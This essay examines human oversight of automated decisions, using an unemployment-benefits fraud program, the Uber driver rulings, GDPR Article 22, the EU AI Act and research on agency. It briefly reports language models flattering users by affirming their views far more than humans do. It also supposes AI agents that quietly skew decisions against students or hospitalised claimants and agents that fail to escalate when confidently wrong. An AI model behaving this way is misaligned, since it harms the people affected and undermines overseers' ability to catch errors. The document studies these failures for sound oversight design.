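Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often add a person to a system without deciding what role that person should serve. They call the usual mistake the MABA-MABA trap, after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers have drawn up since the 1950s. Lawmakers fall into it when they assume that combining a consistent program with a flexible caseworker will produce both qualities, overlooking that the combination is a new system with faults of its own. For example, the crew of the USS John McCain lost track of which station was steering, which could not have happened on a ship with a single wheel or on one that steered itself.

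Lawmakers also ask for a human to do very different jobs. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine such roles, applied here to the benefits office.

| Role | What the caseworker would be there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Reject wrong or biased flags |
| Resilience | Keep payments going when the program breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision more legitimate |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person and not just a file |
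| Accountability | Answer for the outcome |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has looked, or represent human values |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a job that would otherwise disappear |
| Interface | Help claimants to understand and use the system |

Each role requires different working conditions. The caseworker can keep payments going during a breakdown only if she can still process a claim from start to finish, and she needs time to talk to claimants if she is to treat them with respect. Slowing the process down requires hardly any skill, and a compulsory two-day delay might do it just as well. If a law requires only that "a human reviews the decision", the office can choose whichever role costs least, which is probably the stand-in who signs the decision.

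Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the human reviewer's role and then regulate the whole system so that somebody can perform it. That would rule out much token review, but specifying a role doesn't make it possible to perform. If a legislature ordered caseworkers to correct the errors of a program that is right 99 per cent of the time, most of them would do more harm than good.

### Who takes the blame?

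In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the overseer to the crumple zone of a car, but notes that an overseer who takes the blame protects the system and the people who built it, while a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, misunderstood what was happening and stalled the aircraft. They made mistakes, but the automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying and very little time to react.

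Misplaced blame is unfair to the operator and leaves the fault in place. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a human in the loop can protect a faulty system by taking on the accountability for it. Suppose an investigator decides that a claimant lost her benefits because the caseworker was careless. The office retrains or replaces the caseworker, but nobody changes the program, and the next caseworker confirms the same kind of wrong flag. The company that sold the program also has less reason to improve it if the caseworker who signed off is always held responsible for the harm.

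An overseer can still be partly to blame, as when a caseworker has time, information and authority but never opens the files. The difficulty is matching blame to control. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) draws on a proposal by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They hold that people have meaningful control of a system only if it responds to the relevant human reasons and its behaviour can be traced to someone who understands her role and can bear responsibility for the results. In the benefits office, the official who set the threshold for flagging claims may fit that description better than the caseworker.

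### Oversight as a job

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* treats oversight as a job someone has to do for hours at a time. The researchers ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked a language model's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Like many real overseers, they were told that the rules, in this case the university's, required a human overseer.

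Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answers that the model gave too many points, or about making sure that borderline students got fair grades. Some concentrated on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

When the researchers asked what would help, participants wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for and how the AI reached its grades, to contribute something meaningful, and to talk to other overseers. The researchers combined these answers with SMART, a theory of good work in which a job should be stimulating, let people master something, give them autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands. They then listed twelve considerations for designing an overseer's screen.

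Bored and frustrated people probably make poor overseers. But the workshops produced opinions and paper prototypes, so they can't show that happier overseers catch more mistakes. Overseers may enjoy the work more without catching more, since the tests that are most enjoyable to grade aren't necessarily the ones the model got wrong. Redesigning the screen also can't do much about a limit of 15 seconds per answer, which a manager would set in an office.

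Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight also depends on the overseer's relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people the decisions affect. On this account, professionals develop and maintain their expertise by working with others.

Suppose three caseworkers each receive a flagged claim from a different employee of the same bakery. Each claim looks fraudulent on its own. When the caseworkers discuss the claims at lunch, they realise that the bakery has changed its payroll software and that the program that flags claims is misreading the new payslips. If someone reports the error to a developer, she can correct the program.

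Banks fears that AI will make such conversations rarer, because a precise score or a fluent report gives people less reason to ask a colleague. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than humans did, and users preferred and trusted the models that affirmed them. The finding has little bearing on fraud scores, which are not responses to a user's opinion. It matters more if a caseworker asks a chatbot for a second opinion instead of a colleague, who might tell her she is wrong.

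Banks's theory is based mostly on research into how professionals develop expertise, and nobody seems to have tested whether overseers who talk more catch more errors. Colleagues can also pass on bad habits. For example, staff who work closely together may oversee decisions poorly because they all believe a certain neighbourhood is full of cheats. Contact with claimants could correct that, because claimants have information about their own cases that neither the program nor the office has.

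### Green's alternative

Green thinks that improving the reviewer's position isn't enough, and that agencies should have to show that using an algorithm is justified before they use it. He developed this proposal from his survey of 41 policy documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk assessments in American criminal justice or the Allegheny screening tool.

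Policymakers have taken three approaches to human oversight. The least demanding is to restrict decisions made "solely" by a program. The second is to insist that a person keeps the discretion to decide. In Canada, for example, federal agencies that use high-risk systems must leave the final decision to a human. The most demanding is to call for "meaningful" human involvement. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

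Green objects that all three depend on people's ability to oversee algorithms, which most people have not shown in experiments. His more serious charge is that oversight policies give a false sense of security. When the public objects to an unreliable algorithm, the agency promises that a person will check every decision. This weakens the objection, and the agency adopts the algorithm without having to show that it is good enough to use. If something goes wrong, a junior official takes the blame.

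The claim about junior officials fits Elish's cases. The claim that the promise of oversight causes agencies to adopt bad algorithms is harder to show, because some agencies would have adopted them anyway. *Loomis* is perhaps the best example of such an effect, since the Wisconsin court let judges use a disputed risk score on the understanding that it would not determine the sentence.

His remedy, which he calls institutional oversight, has two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why it wants to use an algorithm for an important decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, doesn't suit the decision or isn't trustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with a human in the loop. The agency must also show evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that its proposed form of oversight works. Second, the agency must publish the justification, and it can't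 use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review the justification and has approved it through a democratic process.

Green's proposal would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that human oversight works before using an algorithm, whereas at present critics have to show that it fails, usually after it has harmed somebody. The proposal doesn't depend on who is right about human and machine judgement. If better design can repair oversight, agencies will be able to produce the evidence, and if it can't, they will have to do without the algorithm.

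Such evidence need not be very expensive to produce. Suppose the office has established that its program is right about 99 per cent of the time when it flags a case, and that caseworkers catch half of the wrong flags. By the override condition, their review improves accuracy only if they overturn fewer than about one in 200 of the correct flags. The office could test this by mixing about 600 flags that it knows to be correct into their ordinary work. If the caseworkers overturned none, the office could be 95 per cent confident that they meet the condition. If they overturned one or two, it would need a larger sample. It would also have to repeat the test after every major upgrade to the program.

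### Who oversees the institution?

The office that runs this test also wants to pass it, because it has a backlog and may already have paid for the program. It also chooses which old files to use. If it picks crude forgeries as its examples of fraud and simple cases as its honest claims, the caseworkers will look excellent.

Public approval is meant to guard against that, but the public has its own weaknesses. Most voters will never claim unemployment benefit, and some may like a program because it is harsh. The claimants, who have the most to lose, may have the least time to read a technical report. People who attend a hearing can say whether they want a program to judge fraud at all, which is a question for the public, but they are much less able to judge whether 600 test cases were a fair sample.

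One answer is to design oversight on the assumption that every overseer may fail, including the institution. Crick cites the legal scholar Johann Laux, who calls this approach "institutionalised distrust". Democracies already treat politicians this way, with fixed terms, courts and published records. In the benefits office, somebody other than the manager would choose the test cases, and the people who check the program would be independent of the people who bought it.

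Auditors must be checked too, and adding more checkers would not help if they all failed in the same way. But an outside auditor and a judge will probably share fewer failures than two caseworkers in the same office working to the same target. The auditor may be lazy or ill-informed, but she doesn't have the office's backlog, and a judge who hears a claimant's appeal has no contract with the software company. Michigan's experience with MIDAS supports the use of outside checks, since a later audit exposed errors that human reviewers had let through.

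Outside checks also tend to come only after people have lost their income. The law could require evidence earlier, as Green proposes, but the main European and British rules mostly require other things.

### "Solely automated" decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

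A human can therefore take part before the decision, which may remove it from the scope of Article 22, or step in afterwards as a safeguard once a machine has already made it.

If any signature counted, the first possibility would be an easy way round the law. According to Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), European guidelines address this by requiring human involvement to be meaningful, not merely symbolic, and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

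That test is about the reviewer's position and abilities, and an organisation can pass it without knowing how many errors she catches. Article 22 is based either on the assumption that a competent person with authority will improve the decision, or on the view that people deserve a human decision whatever its quality. Someone who holds the incompatibility view would reply to the first assumption that the law prescribes a mixture of human and machine judgement that doesn't work.

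The EU's highest court has since considered how much the final decision depends on the machine. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, introduces the case, which concerned Schufa, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks to use in deciding whether to lend. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. This can still be true even if a clerk at the bank signs the refusal.

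The ruling closes an obvious gap, but it is hard to apply when a program is very accurate, because even a careful caseworker will nearly always follow it. A court that measured reliance only by how often caseworkers agree with the program would rule against careful and careless offices alike.

### The Uber drivers

The most instructive European litigation about human reviewers concerns the ride-hailing company Uber. In the first round, in March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court decided two cases brought against Uber and one against its competitor Ola (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). In one of the Uber cases, drivers had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its Operational Risk team had made the decisions, and the court accepted this.

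The drivers appealed, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* summarises the appeal court's decision of 4 April 2023 about four of them. Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of the risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols told them to consider other facts as well as the software's result. On paper, two reviewers with these written instructions were better oversight than the benefits office has.

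The court nevertheless found that software alone had made the decisions about three drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. According to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court, the judges found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

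The remaining driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, so the court considered it plausible that a person had really been involved.

The judges thus expected the company to show what its reviewers had done, and a job title and a protocol weren't enough. Of the rules and cases discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring an organisation to prove oversight. But the company had to prove only that a person took part, not that she could tell honest drivers from dishonest ones. An interview is a reasonable sign that somebody considered the driver's account, but a company could interview every driver and ignore what they said.

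Human involvement even deprived the interviewed driver of a right that the other three drivers had. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but the court read this as covering only decisions that are solely automated. The other three were therefore entitled to learn which factors had counted against them and roughly how much, and Uber could not refuse outright by claiming trade secrets.

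Metikoš finds this narrow reading understandable, since the text is unclear, but regrets it. An algorithm may play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and the driver has just as much reason to want an explanation. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted such a request although the decision was not fully automated. The Dutch reading gives companies a reason unrelated to catching errors to put a person in the loop, which is roughly the loophole Green describes.

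After the court ruled against Uber, a further ruling in October 2023 found that the company had failed to comply, with penalties of €584,000 (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

The regulators took longer and imposed a far larger penalty. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority, describes a complaint that a human rights group made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings.

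Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated permanent removals (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also calls the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, so some drivers waited about eight years for a decision that may still change. That is a weak safeguard for someone who lost her income overnight, although the size of the fine may persuade other companies to act sooner. Their cheapest way to avoid a fine for having no human reviewer is to hire someone who signs off on whatever the system decides, so whether they do more will depend on how strictly courts keep examining the reviewers.

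A newer Dutch case suggests that even a conscientious reviewer may be the wrong remedy. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from a writ issued in 2026, a foundation claims on behalf of drivers in seven countries that Uber breaks Article 22 by letting software set their pay and decide who is offered each ride. Biber notes that the 2023 judgments had already treated allocating rides and calculating prices as automated decisions.

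The foundation commissioned economists, whose preliminary report estimates that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch dataset now earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These are one side's allegations, and no court has ruled on them. But a fall in pay shows up only when somebody compares thousands of rides, just as a recruiter can't see hiring bias in one pair of candidates. Someone with authority over the pricing model then has to act on the result.

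### Oversight as a design duty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes much closer to the design view. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

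Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together, the two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs, though neither can ensure that the overseer wants to find mistakes.

The benefits office would probably fall under these rules, because the Act classes systems that help public authorities grant or withdraw essential benefits as high-risk. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as benefits and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical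 devices.

The word "effectively" in Article 14 could support a demand for results. A regulator might reasonably say that a reviewer who misses nine wrong flags in ten isn't overseeing the system effectively. But the Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure one. Builders have to document an assessment of which oversight measures their system needs, and they can do this without ever testing whether caseworkers notice wrong flags in ordinary work. The Act's reference to automation bias has the same weakness, and making people aware of a bias is a modest remedy, given how poorly general warnings have done in experiments.

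Chiodo and colleagues argue that Article 22 and Article 14 both oversimplify the role of the human in the loop. Neither article clearly distinguishes a person who can only stop a machine from one who shapes its work throughout, though the two have very different chances of preventing harm. Banks objects that Article 14 concentrates on the overseer and her machine and leaves out the people around her.

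The Act repairs some of the damage that the narrow Dutch reading caused. The draft Metikoš wrote about gave affected people no right to an explanation. Article 86 of the final version gives that right to people significantly affected by a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system. The right applies even when a person took part in the decision, so an organisation can't avoid it by adding a reviewer.

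### Britain's definition of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can also specify by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement count.

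The Act puts the word "meaningful" into law, whereas in the EU it appears only in guidelines and judgments. But the Act also makes the word less important, because organisations may now make most significant decisions without any human involvement. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The stricter rule survives mainly for decisions based on sensitive information, such as someone's health, ethnic origin or religion.

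For most claimants, then, human review now comes after the decision instead of before it. A caseworker who hears only complaints will see far more wrong decisions per hour than one who checks every flag, and the claimant may tell her about the stay in hospital. But this works only if people who suffer a wrong decision complain. Many of the people MIDAS accused of fraud never saw the questionnaire, and a claimant in hospital may not open her letters.

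The special treatment of health information could work against her. If the program uses the hospital letter, it bases its decision partly on health data, and a person must then be meaningfully involved, outside some narrow exceptions. If the office keeps the letter from the program, the looser rule applies and the office has less to do, but the program would stop her payments because it lacked the explanation for her missed dates.

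Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger protection. Its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, states that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. According to Crick, a chief scientific adviser in the British government writing in a personal capacity, the committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. He adds that the reviewer must have real permission and enough time to act on that view.

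An office could try to meet the committee's standard by having caseworkers record their own verdict before they see the flag. The record would be good evidence that caseworkers judged independently, but not that they judged accurately, since physicians in the trials showed no visible benefit from answering first.

The committee's other recommendations are closer to Green's. It calls for an AI bill with rules graded by risk, approval of high-risk systems before anyone uses them, and an independent oversight body with powers set out in law. None of these recommendations is law yet. Having a regulator approve systems would avoid some of the problems of asking the public to assess technical evidence, but would give the public less say over whether a program should judge the claim at all.

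Crick proposes judging human involvement by whether people can control the system, whether they have the authority to act, and whether the person affected can contest the result. He also says that organisations that claim meaningful oversight should produce evidence of it. A regulator that had to approve the benefits program in advance could ask for that evidence, including how many of the wrong flags the caseworkers caught, how many of the right ones they overturned, and who chose the test cases.

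## Can people keep their agency when automated systems also act?

A regulator can use test cases to measure how many wrong flags the caseworkers catch. The tests don't show whether a claimant can do anything about the flags the caseworkers miss, or whether voters can change a rule they consider cruel. Agency is the capacity to form one's own aims and reasons and to act on them with effect. In the benefits case, three parties have a claim to it: the caseworker who oversees the program, the claimant who may lose her money, and the public, which sets the aims through elections and laws. The program has automated agency, which means it can select and carry out actions without a person choosing each one. The term doesn't imply that the program is conscious.

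### Whose agency?

A change in the office can give agency to one party and take it from another.

| Change in the office | Caseworker | Claimant | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers may depart from any rule | Gains | Depends on who opens the file | Loses some control over the rules |
| The program applies published rules by itself, and claimants can appeal to a tribunal | Loses | Gains grounds for a challenge | Gains control over the rules |
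| A supplier keeps its scoring formula secret, and caseworkers may reject any score | Keeps a veto | Can't tell what to dispute | Can't tell what it has approved |

In the first row, the caseworkers can restore payments to the man who was sitting with his dying brother, but they can also ignore a law that excuses people in hospital if they think it is too generous. In the second row they can do neither, but the claimant knows which rule the program applied, and a tribunal can decide whether it did so correctly. The last row would satisfy a law that requires only a person with authority to reject the output, although neither the claimant nor the voters can find out what goes into the score.

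### Levels of automation

Most thinking about the caseworker's share of control goes back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything without the human. A caseworker who has to approve each flag is at level 5. Each of the next two levels takes some control away from her. At level 6 the program would stop a payment unless she vetoed it within a set time, and at level 7 it would stop the payment and then notify her.

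Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this scale has misled designers into thinking that more automation must mean less human control. He puts automation and control on separate axes, so a design can be high on both. One of his examples is pain relief after surgery. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, so it is low on both axes. A pump that chooses doses from sensor readings is highly automated but gives the patient little control. A pump with a trigger gives the patient control with little automation, apart from a lock that prevents another dose for six to ten minutes. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger but also uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps.

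Jeffrey Heer's *Agency plus automation* (2019) has a similar aim but limits the machine to suggestions. In one of his cases, a tool for cleaning up data, the user highlights part of an entry, and the tool suggests several ways to transform the whole column and previews the results. She can choose one, edit it or ignore them all. In the benefits office, a program might propose several explanations for a gap in a claimant's reports, each linked to a document, and let the caseworker correct them. She would keep more control than she has with a score, but the office would save less time, because nothing happens until she acts.

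*HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of how people and AI agents work together, still uses a single scale. Its five levels of human authority range from an agent working alone to a task that needs a person throughout. A single scale makes sense for any one choice, because either the person or the machine makes the final decision. Shneiderman's designs avoid the trade-off by dividing the task into several choices. The patient decides when she needs relief, and the pump limits the dose to a safe amount. He acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and automation. Until they have them, a company can claim that its product is high on both, and nobody can easily disprove it.

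### From cameras to claimants

In one of Shneiderman's worked examples, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure while its owner chooses the subject and the moment. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of her friend, she can tap her friend's face and take the picture again. His other worked examples, such as thermostats, dishwashers and lifts, are also devices. He discusses legal and financial systems only briefly, noting that people who use them may have time to reflect and consult colleagues.

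These examples don't carry over easily to judgements about people. A camera's owner wants the picture, can see whether it is good, and can easily take another. In a benefits program, the caseworker makes the decision but the claimant lives with the result. The caseworker may never learn that she refused an honest claim, and a late payment won't restore a home the claimant has already lost. She also has no right to set her own standard for who deserves support, as the camera's owner can for what makes a good picture. Giving the caseworker more control could leave the claimant and the public with less, and Shneiderman's axis of human control doesn't distinguish between them.

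The pain pump is a better model because the patient operates it and has information it lacks. As Shneiderman points out, the sensors don't assess the pain she feels. A benefits office could give the claimant a similar control. When the program flagged her for missing three reporting dates, she could press a button marked "I had a reason" and keep her payments for two weeks while she sent in the hospital letter. Some people would press it dishonestly, so the office would need a limit like the pump's lock, perhaps one pause every six months. A decision about a person would then combine high automation with high human control, but the claimant would hold much of the control that oversight laws try to give the caseworker.

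### Feeling in control

Psychologists have studied how automation affects the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. In an early experiment, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012, *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*) put 13 people with no particular flying expertise in front of a flight simulator. When another aircraft appeared in their path, avoiding it required choosing a new heading, dialling it in and pressing a button to engage it. Each participant completed nine trials under each of four arrangements: the autopilot did none of these steps, chose the heading, chose it and dialled it in, or did everything while the participant watched.

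Participants rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre and estimated the time between pressing the button and seeing whether the manoeuvre had worked. People usually perceive a shorter gap between an action and its effect when the action is voluntary, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. The ratings fell and the estimates grew with every step that the autopilot took over. In the third arrangement, which is close to confirming a flag, the machine prepared everything and the person pressed the button. Participants felt less in control there than when they dialled in the heading themselves, but more than when they only watched.

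The ratings alone are weak evidence of a change in experience, because participants who reported doing less had actually done less. The time estimates are better evidence, but with full automation there was no button press to time, so participants estimated the interval from a light instead. The effect also did not appear at the shortest delay.

Later experiments support the finding only in part. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), people also felt less in control as a robot acted more independently. But *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) found that help could increase that sense of control. Across two experiments, sixty people used a joystick to follow a moving target while a computer secretly reduced their errors. Their sense of control rose with the amount of help and began to decline only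 when the computer removed more than 90 per cent of the error. Unlike the people in the flight simulator, they never stopped steering, and they could see that they were doing well.

Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution may be enough to preserve an operator's sense of agency. That could make a machine more pleasant to use, but it is worrying for oversight, because the participants felt most in control while a computer was correcting most of their mistakes. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) asked people to stop a moving circle by pressing a key, and told them that in most trials it would stop regardless of what they did. People felt more in control of stopping the circle when it flashed as they pressed the key, although the flash had no effect on its movement. An office could probably make its caseworkers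 feel more in control in the same way.

Better information can also strengthen people's sense of control. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, found that people had a stronger sense of agency when a system displayed its confidence in each option than when it displayed nothing. That display gave people useful information, but a regulator who only asked caseworkers whether they feel in control couldn't distinguish it from a flashing button that gave them none. The regulator would need to test what happens when caseworkers try to change a decision.

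The feeling of control may still affect how people act. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), students inflated a virtual balloon that earned more money as it grew but paid nothing if it burst. They took fewer risks when a computer did the pumping, and in a second experiment more automation was associated with a weaker sense of control and less risk-taking. A caseworker who feels little control over a decision might similarly avoid the risk of overriding the system, though a game played for small sums is weak evidence for that.

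### Control without reviewing each case

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful control. The first, *tracking*, is that a system responds to human reasons, meaning it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The second, *tracing*, is that someone who understands the system can answer for it. Neither condition requires a person to feel in control or have a button to press. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends both conditions to AI agents.

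An office can test tracking the way it would test for the influence of a postcode, by running the same file with and without the hospital letter. If the law excuses people in hospital, the recommendation should change. Tracing can fail even if the program passes this test, for example if nobody can explain what a supplier's update did. A caseworker's signature doesn't fix this, because she doesn't understand the update either.

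The harder question is which reasons the system should track. Baum and colleagues distinguish reasons that are close to an action from more distant ones, such as plans, values and the duties of a job. A self-driving car may brake and change lanes for the right immediate reasons and still hurry when its owner would rather arrive safely. In another of their examples, an AI agent manages a professor's correspondence. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a slot that is already taken. But over a week it turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice, even though the professor cares a great deal about supervising them.

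Suppose the benefits office uses a similar agent to request documents and stop payments when nobody replies. Over a month, it mostly stops payments to people in hospital, who are slow to answer letters. Every stop follows the rule, so a caseworker who checked each one against it would approve them all. People can therefore keep control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense without reviewing each case, and some of that control requires looking at many cases together.

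Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge should write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh, and when it must hand over to a person. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. For the benefits office, an agenda might forbid the agent from stopping payments to anyone with a recent hospital record and require it to pass those files to a caseworker.

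Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can list every relevant reason in advance, so they want the agenda to be revised repeatedly. But some people will suffer from an omission before anyone notices it. If the agent wrongly stops payments to 40 people in hospital each month, and the office inspects the pattern every three months, about 120 people lose their income before the inspection.

The rules for handing decisions to a person can also miss mistakes. In the design that *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes, an agent can request human input when it is uncertain, and a coordinating program decides whether the request reaches a person. The program can also start a review when it detects something unusual. But an agent that is confidently wrong won't request input, and the program may miss the mistake if it looks routine. The office therefore needs some triggers that don't depend on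 the agent's uncertainty, such as the hospital record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends setting the points for human decisions according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is.

What a person can correct depends on which part of an agent's work she reviews. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's general plan can't catch an error in its details. A manager may approve a plan to "chase missing documents" without knowing that the agent is writing to old addresses. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that when one supervisor has many agents, choosing what to check becomes a large part of the job.

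Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets the agenda must answer for the results even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. That would move responsibility from the caseworker at the end of the process to the official who chose the agent's limits. This is fairer than a moral crumple zone, provided the official really could change those limits.

### The person the decision is about

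An official can have meaningful control of a program that tracks her reasons perfectly but does not track the claimant's at all. Ji (2026) objects in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person subject to the decision has room to understand, question and reshape it.

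Ji takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big, often irreversible choices that people make knowing what they are giving up. The illusion of opting arises when a system appears to offer such a choice but weakens a person's capacity to make it. Suppose the benefits program offers an unemployed woman three training courses, ranked by how soon they lead to work. She chooses the warehouse course. She had once thought about nursing, but it takes three years, so it never appeared on the list. A caseworker who checked the ranking for errors would find none, because the warehouse course does lead to work soonest.

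Ji makes a related criticism of research on recourse, which looks for ways to show people what they could change to get a different result. The woman might learn from the program that a driving licence would improve her score. That advice helps only if she wants what the score measures, and someone else has already chosen that goal.

The point about emphasis is fair, and Wilson and colleagues also observe that people seldom describe decision subjects as being "in the loop". But Ji argues philosophically and gives no evidence of how often people lose choices in this way. Human advisers can narrow a person's options too. The argument also fits some decisions much better than others. If a woman's payments stop by mistake, she wants the money back before her rent is due, and a caseworker who catches the mistake has helped her.

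One of Ji's remedies, "counterfactual reparation", applies even to that case. It means restoring the alternatives that a decision closed off as well as repairing its direct effects. If the woman gave up a college place because her payments stopped, back pay won't restore it. The office would also have to help her return to the course, which would cost more but better match what she lost.

### A power to contest

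Some legal scholars want people to have the power to challenge automated decisions about them. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Marco Almada treats human intervention as a way to do this, and argues that designers should build this in from the start. For the benefits program, that would mean storing the version of the rules used to decide each claim, showing the claimant which records were used, and letting her correct a single entry without starting again.

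In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that individuals should have a legal right to contest automated decisions. American proposals had mostly concentrated on checking systems before use, and they want this right as well as those checks. They model it on due process, the principle that government must treat people fairly before it takes something from them. They classify such rights along two axes. A right may consist of precise rules, such as a reply within 14 days, or of a broad standard, such as a fair review. It may also regulate only the procedure, or give the person substantive grounds for winning. A claimant who has only procedural rights may explain her stay in hospital at a fair hearing and still lose.

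Letting people contest decisions can also make human review more accurate. Suppose the program stops 1,000 payments a month and is right about 900 of them. Half of the 100 honest claimants appeal, as do a tenth of the other 900. The caseworker has 140 appeals, 50 of them from honest claimants. By the override condition, she does more good than harm if she is over 1.8 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If she reviewed all 1,000 decisions, she would need to be over nine times as likely to do so. She can also spend nearly eleven minutes on each appeal in the 25 hours it would take to give every file ninety seconds.

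The other 50 honest claimants get no review at all, though random checks of decisions that nobody contested would find some of them.

An ordinary appeal also checks whether a decision followed the existing rules. The man who missed his dates because his brother was dying may find that the program applied the rule correctly. He would then need someone to change the rule, which in a democracy is partly the public's job.

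### The public's share in the reasons

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) concerns government that relies on algorithms to structure and make its decisions. He argues that for public decisions to be legitimate, the people who must obey them should be able to take part in making them and understand the reasons, even when the results are good. Governments adopt algorithms because they work well, but the ones that work best may be too complicated for most people to follow. Citizens could then lose influence over decisions even as those decisions improve. The argument resembles an older objection to rule by experts, that people may reasonably refuse to obey rulers whose wisdom they cannot assess.

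This worry would remain even if the caseworkers were excellent and every justified appeal succeeded. Suppose the program flags self-employed people more often because of a pattern among several thousand inputs. If nobody can state the pattern, voters can't debate whether it is a good reason to investigate someone.

One reply to Danaher is that voters never knew each caseworker's reasons either, much as Woods argues that critics compare machines with an ideal official. But voters could read the law that the caseworker was supposed to apply. A program that applies the legislature's rule on hospital stays doesn't change the reasons available to the public. Danaher's argument is much stronger when a program derives its criteria from old records, because those criteria replace reasons that people could have discussed.

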